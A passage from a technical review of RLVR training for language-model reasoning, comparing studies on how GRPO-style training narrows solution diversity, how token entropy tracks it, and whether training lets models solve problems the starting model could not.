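Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse training that does include a KL penalty. In their setting, N samples from the starting policy π₀ determine which correct responses get a reward. A correct response that the samples missed gets zero, like a wrong one. Training then finds the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π₀), and the solution is

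π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e², or about 7.4. If the samples include all three strategies, the probabilities of A, B and C rise to 52%, 10% and 3%, and their ratios stay the same. If the samples don't include C, its probability falls from 1% to 0.45%, and A goes from being 16 times as likely as C to 118 times as likely.

Gai and colleagues describe two biases. Selection bias means that more common correct responses are more likely to be sampled. Reinforcement bias means that a correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had. Proportional gains don't change the relative shares of correct responses, and the paper's diversity measure depends only on those shares. In this theory, the mix therefore narrows only because sampling misses some correct responses. If none were missed, the KL-penalised optimum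 would act like an ideal filter that removes only some of the probability on incorrect responses.

While correct responses become less varied, wrong ones become more varied, because common errors are more likely to be sampled and so lose more probability than rare ones. Overall entropy combines these opposite changes in a single figure.

The penalty preserves diversity less well when strategies differ in how often they work. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if the gap between its reward and the second-best's is large enough relative to β. In the earlier example, where strategies A and C start out equally common but A succeeds on 60% of attempts and C on 20%, the optimal ratio of A to C is exp(0.4/β). That gives a 60/40 split at β = 1 but 98/2 at β = 0.1. So a fixed penalty can preserve the mix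 among equally reliable strategies and still eliminate one that is less reliable on average, even if it is the only one that works on certain problems.

The number of attempts needed to reveal the loss varies. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO beat the starting model by 9.5 points at pass@1 and was still 0.7 points ahead at 2,048 attempts, but it was 3.8 points behind at 8,192.

### Medium-sized groups and easy problems

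Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group updates the policy without containing a particular rare solution. If the solution has probability τ and the overall success rate is p, the probability for a group of N rollouts is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (p − τ)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that a group misses the solution, and the other two remove the groups with no signal. Very small groups often have no signal, so they do little harm, and very large groups usually include the solution. The risk is highest at intermediate group sizes, which most training runs use.

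They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The table sets their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks beside the calculated risk for strategy C in the running example:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses C | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 55% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 75% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 82% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
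| 32 | 72% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Coverage is lowest at a group size of eight and partly recovers in larger groups. This overall shape fits the theory, but the theory can't predict where the low point falls because p and τ differ between problems and change during training. The researchers also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that the starting model rarely wrote. The negative log-probability of these solutions rose by 0.68 with groups of eight, compared with 0.19 with groups of two and 0.52 with groups of 32.

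A lack of signal is a less plausible explanation for the result with groups of two. That model's pass@1 came within three points of the best, so it had clearly learned a lot, yet its pass@256 was higher than before training.

Plyusov and colleagues attribute much of this concentration to easy problems. When a group of sampled answers contains many correct ones, training mostly reinforces solutions that are already common, so F-GRPO multiplies the group's advantages by (1 − share correct)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with one correct answer in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. Average pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 70.3, and pass@1 rose from 37.3 to 38.6. Across three models and three GRPO-style algorithms, pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points, and average pass@1 never fell.

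The weighting also makes the updates smaller overall, and one control suggests that this accounts for much of the gain in mathematics. Ordinary GRPO, with its learning rate lowered to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates, reached 69.2, which is 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained. The lower learning rate explained much less of the gain on benchmarks outside mathematics, where it raised pass@256 from 55.9 to 57.9, while F-GRPO reached 63.3. The evidence for blaming easy problems in particular therefore comes more from the other benchmarks than from the mathematics scores.

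A decline in pass@k does not prove that a model has lost strategies within each problem, because the model may instead have stopped solving some problems. In an experiment with mazes, the verifier accepted only one sequence of moves per maze, so there were no alternative solutions to lose, but pass@k still fell during training. By the end, GRPO's pass@256 ranged from 67.3% to 76.9% over six group sizes, barely above its pass@1 of 65.6% to 75.8%. The model had become so consistent that extra attempts hardly helped. With F-GRPO at γ = 0.5, pass@256 ranged from 75.9% to 96.5%.

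### Losses on rarely solved problems

Zhou uses the term pass@k inversion for a rise in pass@1 combined with a fall in pass@k at large k. To find which problems are responsible, the study sorts them by the starting model's success rate. "Boundary" problems are those the starting model solves in between about 0.2% and 10% of attempts. The lower limit comes from requiring more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

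On such a problem, most groups of eight contain no success and give no gradient. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the shared parameters and make the policy more certain overall. If this happens before training has reinforced the rare correct path, the policy concentrates on an incorrect one. This sharpening does no harm on easy problems, where the dominant path is already correct, or on problems the model cannot solve anyway. Zhou therefore predicts that the losses will be concentrated on boundary problems.

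Over three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. On boundary problems, however, pass@256 fell by 39 points, and the trained model failed on an average of 654 problems that the starting model had solved. The size of this loss is uncertain, because an appendix lists only 201 lost problems across all categories, and the two counts can't be on the same scale.

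The proposed safeguard, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), draws eight samples from the starting model for each problem. If at least one is correct, the problem gets the usual GRPO update. If none is, training only penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model on that problem. Zhou compared this with simpler changes in single runs:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
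|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty everywhere | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Anchoring for a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| GRPO without the problems that PBA would anchor | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

Stopping early gave the same pass@1 as the full run and lost less than half as much on boundary problems. The last 700 steps therefore reduced coverage without improving single-attempt accuracy.

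Leaving out the problems with no success in eight samples reduced the boundary loss from 39 points to 12. Removing them should have made little difference if they simply lacked a signal, so some of the damage must come from training on them. This may happen when a group occasionally contains one success, and training makes the other seven rollouts less likely, along with everything they share with correct paths. Part of the improvement may also come from fewer updates overall, since anchoring problems at random helped too.

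### Where the predictions differ

These accounts agree that the verifier treats all correct responses alike and that a small group of samples often misses the rare ones. Gai and colleagues and Zhou both derive that, with complete information, the KL-penalised optimum would make every correct response more probable, so they attribute the damage to limited sampling. In line with this, adding a KL penalty raised GRPO's pass@256 from 64.1 to 72.0 in the mathematics tests by Plyusov and colleagues, with almost no loss in pass@1. Outside mathematics, it raised the score only from 55.9 to 60.0, still well below the starting model's 70.7.

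Testing larger groups should separate the effect of missed samples from the drift that Lochab and colleagues derive. If missed samples were the whole problem, a large enough group would preserve the mix of correct responses. The drift depends on the probabilities, so it would continue at any group size. In a simulation by Plyusov and colleagues with 128,000 possible outputs, groups of 131,072 let nearly all correct outputs keep at least their original probability. This doesn't rule out the drift, because an output's share of correct responses can fall even while its probability stays above its starting value. In the worked example, C's share drops from 5% to about 1%, but its probability stays above the original 1% until the success rate nears 90%. A direct test would therefore have to measure each output's share of correct responses.

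The accounts also differ on which problems to train on less. F-GRPO reduces the weight of easy problems, while PBA keeps them at full weight and trains less on hard ones. In the run without the hard problems, easy problems made up a larger share of the training and coverage still improved, which is some evidence against the view that easy problems do most of the harm. Yet *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which attributes the harm to further updates on problems that are already solved, reports better coverage from nearly the opposite choice, training only on problems without an observed success.

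Such different remedies can all work partly because each reduces the total amount of sharpening. A lower learning rate recovered most of F-GRPO's gain on mathematics, and early stopping recovered a little over a third of PBA's. Which problems are anchored probably matters too, because PBA did better than anchoring the same proportion of problems chosen at random, but that comparison comes from one run and one random selection.

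## Entropy as a gauge of exploration, and methods that hold it up

To track how much a policy has sharpened, developers usually measure its token entropy, which requires no extra samples and no decision about which solutions share a strategy. At each position in a rollout, the model gives each possible next token v a probability π(v), and h is the entropy of this distribution.

Training logs record the average of h over all positions in a batch. Most positions add almost nothing to this average because the next token is nearly certain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found higher entropy in Qwen2.5-7B at words such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its own work. Entropy was also higher in sentences unlike those the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

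### Entropy falls as accuracy rises

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or any other control on entropy. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then declined towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

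Accuracy on validation problems, R, closely followed the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where H is token entropy and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the predicted ceiling. Curves fitted to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve.

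A good fit doesn't prove that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate, because two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will often fit a curve with two free constants. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the loss is necessary by holding entropy near its starting value of 0.37 during GRPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the uncontrolled run. The fitted curve describes only uncontrolled runs, so this result doesn't contradict it, and Cui and colleagues doubt that the curve is universal. But the result means that the predicted ceiling applies to a particular way of training rather than to the model itself.

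### The covariance behind the fall

The change in entropy at one position depends on how an update moves the logits z there. For a small update,

Δh ≈ −Cov(ln π(v), Δz(v))

with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the model. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If an update raises the likelier token's logit by 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.020 nats, and the exact figure is 0.019. If the update raises the other token's logit instead, entropy rises by about 0.020.

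A second formula connects the logits to the reward. If every logit were a separate parameter and training used plain gradient steps, a token's logit would change by ηπ(v)A(v), where η is the learning rate and A(v) is the token's advantage. Entropy then falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and rises when rare ones do. If a model is more often right when it is confident, its entropy will mostly fall. The same formula, applied to whole strategies instead of tokens, gave the drift towards common strategies in the previous section.

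Entropy falls mostly because training reinforces successful rollouts, whose tokens are mostly ones the model already favoured. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, entropy was 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages.

### Two tests that seem to disagree

Cui and colleagues plotted the covariance beside the fall in entropy during GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. Both were large early in training and then settled at a lower level, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. Jin and colleagues found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under five training settings. A year later, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reported a much stronger relation. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between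 checkpoints, with an R² of 0.937 and a median error of 12.7%.

| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B |
| Runs | Five GRPO settings | 11 runs with six training objectives |
| Interval | Between training steps | Between saved checkpoints, four intervals per run |
| Covariance of log-probability with | The advantage, with and without the factor π | The measured change in logits |
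| Result | Weak correlations | R² of 0.937 |

The last difference in set-up explains most of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues measured the actual change in the logits and put it into the first formula, which is close to a mathematical identity for small changes, whatever caused them. Their result confirms that the approximation stays accurate over a sizeable part of a training run. Jin and colleagues used the advantage in place of the measured logit change, so their test also depended on the second formula, which is probably where the theory fails.

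Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimizer explains the weak correlations. The second formula assumes plain gradient steps, but language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The formula also assumes a separate parameter for every logit, but in a real network an update for one token moves the logits of many others. Noise in the changes between single steps would also weaken any correlation. Clipping can't be the main cause, because the correlations were also weak with one update per batch, when clipping has no effect. Training the same model with plain gradient descent would help to separate the other explanations.

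### Entropy bonuses and shaped advantages

The oldest remedy adds an entropy bonus, αH, to the training objective, so each update also pushes the token distributions to be flatter. The coefficient α is hard to set because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes entropy rise sharply. In a run by Cheng and colleagues, entropy spiked after 1,500 steps.

The entropy bonus applies even where only one token makes sense. A model can raise its entropy at such a position by about 0.17 nats if it spreads 1% of the probability evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens. If it did this at every position, over 99% of 500-token responses would contain at least one irrelevant token.

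An adaptive version applies the bonus only while entropy is below a chosen floor. At each step, the bonus's coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the floor and falls by the same amount otherwise. Jin and colleagues used this method to keep entropy near its starting value.

Cheng and colleagues use entropy in a different way, adding a term to each token's advantage:

A′ = A + min(αh, |A|/κ)

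With the paper's GRPO settings of α = 0.4 and κ = 2, the bonus for a token with an entropy of 1 nat raises its advantage from 1 to 1.4 in a successful rollout, and from −1 to −0.6 in a failed one. The bonus is capped at |A|/2, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward. Training treats the entropy h as a constant, so the bonus doesn't directly push the model towards higher entropy. It reinforces uncertain choices more strongly when they led to a correct answer, which makes the model more certain of them. Entropy therefore fell further than in ordinary training, to 0.17 after 2,000 steps compared with 0.34.

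So this method doesn't hold entropy up, but it still improved coverage in tests. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised pass@16 on MATH from 65.4 to 74.0 and pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 46.7 to 56.7. Both scores remained well below the starting model's 88.8 and 66.7. On AIME 2025, the trained model beat the starting model 53.3 to 50.0, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

### Changing the clipping limits

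With GRPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with probability 0.01 needs at least 13 batches to reach 0.1. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, raises only the upper limit, to 1.28, which cuts the minimum to 10 batches. The change mainly helps rare tokens in successful rollouts, because likely tokens have less room to grow.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy because it stops rare tokens from gaining probability, while clipping at the lower limit raises entropy because it protects tokens from further penalties. The clipping limits changed entropy even when rewards were random, so entropy can change without the model learning anything about which answers are correct.

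Jin and colleagues found that, with four updates per batch, raising the upper limit increased entropy from 0.018 to 0.539, while removing both limits increased it only to 0.067. With a single update per batch and the usual limits, entropy was 0.118.

### Restraining the tokens that sharpen most

Each token's contribution to the covariance is its log-probability minus the average, multiplied by its advantage minus the average. A few tokens contribute most of the covariance, and Cui and colleagues propose two ways of limiting their effect. Clip-Cov removes a small random sample of the high-contribution tokens from the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest contributions but penalises the policy for changing their probabilities.

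The settings in *What Broke & Why* clipped only about two tokens in 10,000 and kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 in a long run with an agent.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation that Cui and colleagues wrote for the verl training software, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
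| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These averages differ slightly from simple means of the seven scores, but the improvements are similar. The gains are much larger for the 32B model, where KL-Cov raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 36.8.

Clip-Cov can still fail. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7B model with it, accuracy on MATH in one run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit without giving an answer. Around the time of the collapse, most updates had neither reward differences to learn from nor tokens for Clip-Cov to clip.

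### Choosing positions instead of tokens

An entropy bonus can also target the positions where the choice of token is most likely to matter. There is some evidence that these positions drive learning late in training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that once accuracy levels off, learning concentrates on a small set of tokens with high entropy and large gradients.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, short for Position-Aware Entropy Calibration, select positions as follows:

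1. **Remove the tail.** At each position, PAEC keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a fixed total probability, and computes entropy over those. This avoids rewarding irrelevant tokens.
2. **Score the position.** The score is this entropy divided by its maximum possible value, plus 0.3 times a measure of how close the top two tokens are. That measure is 1 for a tie and 0.4 for an 80/20 split.
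3. **Weight the positions.** Those scoring above the 80th percentile of their response get the most weight, with a gradual transition instead of a hard cut-off.
4. **Add a bonus and a floor.** The objective includes a bonus for the weighted average entropy and a penalty if that average falls below a set fraction of its initial value.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 720 steps and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

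| Method | Majority-vote accuracy | Single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 37.8 | 31.6 |
| KL-Cov | 37.8 | 31.6 |
| Bonus with an adaptive coefficient | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| PAEC without the floor penalty | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| PAEC without position weights | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| PAEC | 41.6 | 32.7 |

The majority-vote result depends on very few problems. Three of the five benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, and a net gain of nine problems on them accounts for almost all of PAEC's 6.1-point lead over GRPO. Yang and colleagues also compared settings on the same benchmarks, and the settings they adopted scored highest, which probably inflates PAEC's scores a little. Targeting positions is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it beats an adaptive bonus.

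### The remedies side by side

Jin and colleagues tested nearly all of these methods except PAEC on the same model and data. They added two of their own. One randomly removes as many positive-advantage tokens from the update as Clip-Cov would remove. The other gives positive-advantage tokens less weight when entropy is below 0.2 and more when it is above. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and every method below the second GRPO row also used four updates per batch:

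| Training | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive bonus, floor at 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Entropy-shaped advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
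| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

Entropy varies by a factor of more than 30 across the trained models, but pass@1 varies by only about two points. Coverage is more sensitive to entropy, as the two runs with entropy below 0.02 have the lowest pass@64, at about 71, while the others range from 73 to 76. Above 0.02, higher entropy brings no obvious benefit, since the run with the highest entropy is in the middle of the group.

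Clip-Cov had higher coverage than GRPO with four updates per batch, including a five-point gain on the 500 MATH problems, which is too large to attribute to a few lucky answers. Removing tokens at random gave the same pass@1 but less coverage, so choosing them by covariance does seem to help. But plain GRPO with one update per batch recovered most of the coverage gain, though it lost about one point in pass@1. The remedies may therefore partly be fixing damage from reusing each batch several times.

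The gains also didn't carry over to code and instruction-following benchmarks, where every trained version had a lower average pass@64 than the starting model.

### Why entropy can mislead

The entropy of whole responses combines several kinds of variation, which Yu and colleagues separate exactly. If a response succeeds with probability P, then

H(response) = H(success or failure) + P · H(correct responses) + (1 − P) · H(wrong responses)

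The entropy of the correct responses splits further, into variation between strategies and variation in how the model words each one.

In the running example, the model succeeds 20% of the time, and its correct responses are split 80/15/5 among strategies A, B and C. Suppose it also has ten equally likely wrong approaches and 100 equally likely ways to word any response. Wording then contributes 4.61 of the 7.07 nats of total entropy, the choice of wrong approach 1.84, uncertainty about success 0.50, and the mix of correct strategies only 0.12. If the model used A for every correct response and dropped B and C, total entropy would fall by less than 2%.

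Token entropy has the same problem, since a choice between "so" and "therefore" can raise it as much as a choice between two strategies. In Jin and colleagues' runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, token entropy closely tracked the variety of word sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.89. It is therefore a good gauge of how much the wording varies, but wording is much easier to vary than strategy.

A fall in token entropy can also be harmless. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed rollouts than in successful ones for all 12 models they compared, including the two starting models. The difference persisted when they compared rollouts for the same questions, although for two models it was within the margin of error. For example, if failed rollouts average 0.6 nats per token and successful ones 0.3, raising the success rate from 20% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.54 to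 0.39, even if neither kind of rollout changes.

A model can have very low token entropy and still use different strategies. An average of 0.018 nats per token over a 500-token response adds up to 9 nats, the entropy of about 8,000 equally likely texts. A single choice between strategies with the 80/15/5 split would contribute only 0.001 nats to that average.

Yu and colleagues checked how many strategies actually survived. They sorted valid correct solutions by strategy, audited the sorting against human judgments, and calculated an effective number of strategies, exp(H), for each problem. (For the 80/15/5 split, it is 1.85.) Every trained model had lost some variety, but the losses were modest:

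| Training | 3B: strategies kept | 3B: pass@64 on MATH | 7B: strategies kept | 7B: pass@64 on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100% | 92.8 | 100% | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 94.2% | 93.0 | 89.6% | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 91.2 | 88.8% | 92.6 |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 93.6 | 92.3% | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 93.2 | 96.2% | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.6 | 85.9% | 89.6 |

EP-GRPO and GTPO are two other variants of GRPO. GTPO's token entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet it kept about 85% of the effective number of strategies. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, as we would expect if variety helps with repeated attempts. This is only suggestive, though, because there was one run per method and five or six methods at each model size.

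Token entropy can also be misleadingly high, as in the models described earlier whose token entropy rose during training while their answers became more alike.

### Effective entropy

One response to these problems is to measure entropy only over correct responses. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, define effective entropy as

H_eff = −Σ_y R(y) π(y) ln π(y)

where R(y) is again the verifier's 0/1 reward. Their method, VEPO, adds β times this quantity to the GRPO objective. The extra term reinforces each correct rollout with weight β(−ln π(y) − 1), so rarer correct responses get a stronger push and wrong ones get none.

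This removes variation among wrong answers, but effective entropy still depends on accuracy as well as diversity. It equals P times (H_correct − ln P), where P is the success rate and H_correct is the entropy among correct responses. If we treat each strategy in the running example as a single response, effective entropy is 0.44 at a 20% success rate and 0.65 at 50%, with the 80/15/5 split unchanged. The measure also counts differences in wording as diversity. And since longer responses generally have lower probabilities, VEPO tends to favour long correct solutions over short ones, whether or not their strategy is unusual.

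Fu and colleagues compared VEPO with GRPO and an ordinary entropy bonus on six mathematics benchmarks, using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | 1.5B pass@1 | 1.5B pass@32 | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 77.2 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7 | 69.5 | 59.2 | 76.9 |
| VEPO | 50.6 | 71.6 | 61.1 | 78.5 |

VEPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in pass@1 with each of three random seeds at both sizes. Most of the other remedies have weaker evidence that their gains are repeatable.

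They also counted strategies directly, on the 441 MATH problems where the 7B models trained with GRPO and VEPO each had at least eight correct solutions among 32 samples. They compared exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model, so higher accuracy could not inflate the count. After removing the final answers, they grouped solutions with similar text embeddings, with the similarity threshold set to match human judgments of whether two solutions shared a plan. On held-out pairs, 88% of the pairs the method grouped together shared a strategy, and it found 84% of the pairs that shared one.

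Eight correct solutions from the GRPO model used 2.31 strategies on average, compared with 2.68 for VEPO, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The share using the most common strategy was 68% for GRPO and 61% for VEPO. So VEPO did more than vary the wording, at least on problems that both models solve fairly often. The count leaves out the hardest problems, where a rare strategy could matter most. It also leaves out the starting model, so we can't tell whether VEPO added strategies or only lost fewer than GRPO. Without a count for the ordinary entropy bonus, we also can't tell how much of the difference came from restricting the bonus to correct responses.

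## Whether training reaches solutions the starting model lacked

Counting a model's strategies on problems it already solves doesn't show whether training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that current RLVR only makes it easier to sample correct solutions that the starting model could already produce. The paper won a Best Paper Runner-up Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but several groups have since disputed its conclusion.

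The two sides often answer different questions. A solution that doesn't appear when the starting model is tested may be impossible for that model or just very rare. Training can enable a model to solve some new problems while reducing the total number it solves. Results from small research models also may not hold for the leading companies' most capable models.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. They also tested coding models and a model that solves mathematics problems containing images. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

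The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts, the pattern Zhou calls pass@k inversion. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Two trained models with unusually strong results on AIME 2024 led by up to 30 points at first but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

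How far coverage falls depends on how long training lasts. In the researchers' own runs with Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems, pass@256 was less than a point below the starting model's after 150 steps of GRPO, but 5.2 points below it after 450. Over those last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points. The starting model doesn't always have the higher pass@k at large k, however. In a comparison of six algorithms, models trained with three of them had a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on the same problems, and all six did on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set.

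Low entropy explains only part of the loss in pass@k. At a temperature high enough to match the starting model's entropy, a trained model's pass@k improved a little but stayed below the starting model's.

They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of coding problems, the trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

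### What perplexity can show

Two models can solve the same problems in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also compared the solutions themselves. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1.2 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.83. For each of two AIME problems, the researchers sampled 16 responses from the starting model and 16 from the trained one. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the starting model as the more predictable of its own responses. The researchers concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the starting model's distribution.

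Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the model is very unlikely to take a crucial step. For example, if a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.20 and the probability of one decisive token drops to 0.0001, the perplexity rises only to 1.21, but the model would take that step once in 10,000 attempts. A low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the starting model would find the solution in practice.

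Strictly speaking, the starting model lacks only the responses that truncated sampling rules out. Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, which excludes some unlikely tokens no matter how many attempts the model gets. This restriction makes it more impressive that the starting models caught up, but it may also have caused some of their failures.

### The contrast with distillation

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model's pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k, as we would expect when a stronger model supplies the solutions.

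Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and RLVR more closely, using the same starting model and dataset for both and the DAPO recipe for RLVR. With 256 attempts per problem on OlympiadBench, fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while RLVR gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, RLVR scored 40.8% and fine-tuning 36.0% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts RLVR scored 55.2% and fine-tuning 66.9%. So the starting model's coverage had room to improve, but RLVR didn't improve it.

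### Gains and losses, problem by problem

A pass@k curve shows only the net change. Wu and colleagues matched the results of each trained model with those of its starting model, problem by problem, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed. For the models below, the number of attempts ranged from 1,024 to 16,384, depending on the benchmark:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
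|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Luck affects both counts, since a single lucky attempt among thousands counts as solving a problem. But if training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses. Luck could therefore explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

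The ProRL rows matter most because the developers of this recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning argue that such training does expand what a model can solve, especially in areas where the starting model is weak. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep the model exploring over a long run, it uses GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, removes groups without a signal, and applies a KL penalty whose reference policy it resets from time to time. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote the study by Wu and colleagues, so these counts don't come from opponents of ProRL.

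The ProRL claim holds up on some tasks. In three kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. In others, the starting model caught up or moved ahead when given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of problems in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, training raised the one-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

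The raw counts also make losses look more likely than they were, because the starting model solved about three times as many problems as it failed to solve, which left more to lose than to gain. Version 2 of ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model solved and gained 5.7% of those it didn't. In mathematics, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%, although that gain is only nine problems.

Training does seem to have changed how the model handled the problems it gained. Wu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, where lower perplexity means the model predicted the solution better. Perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 on the OlympiadBench problems that ProRL gained and rose from 1.51 to 1.83 on those it lost.

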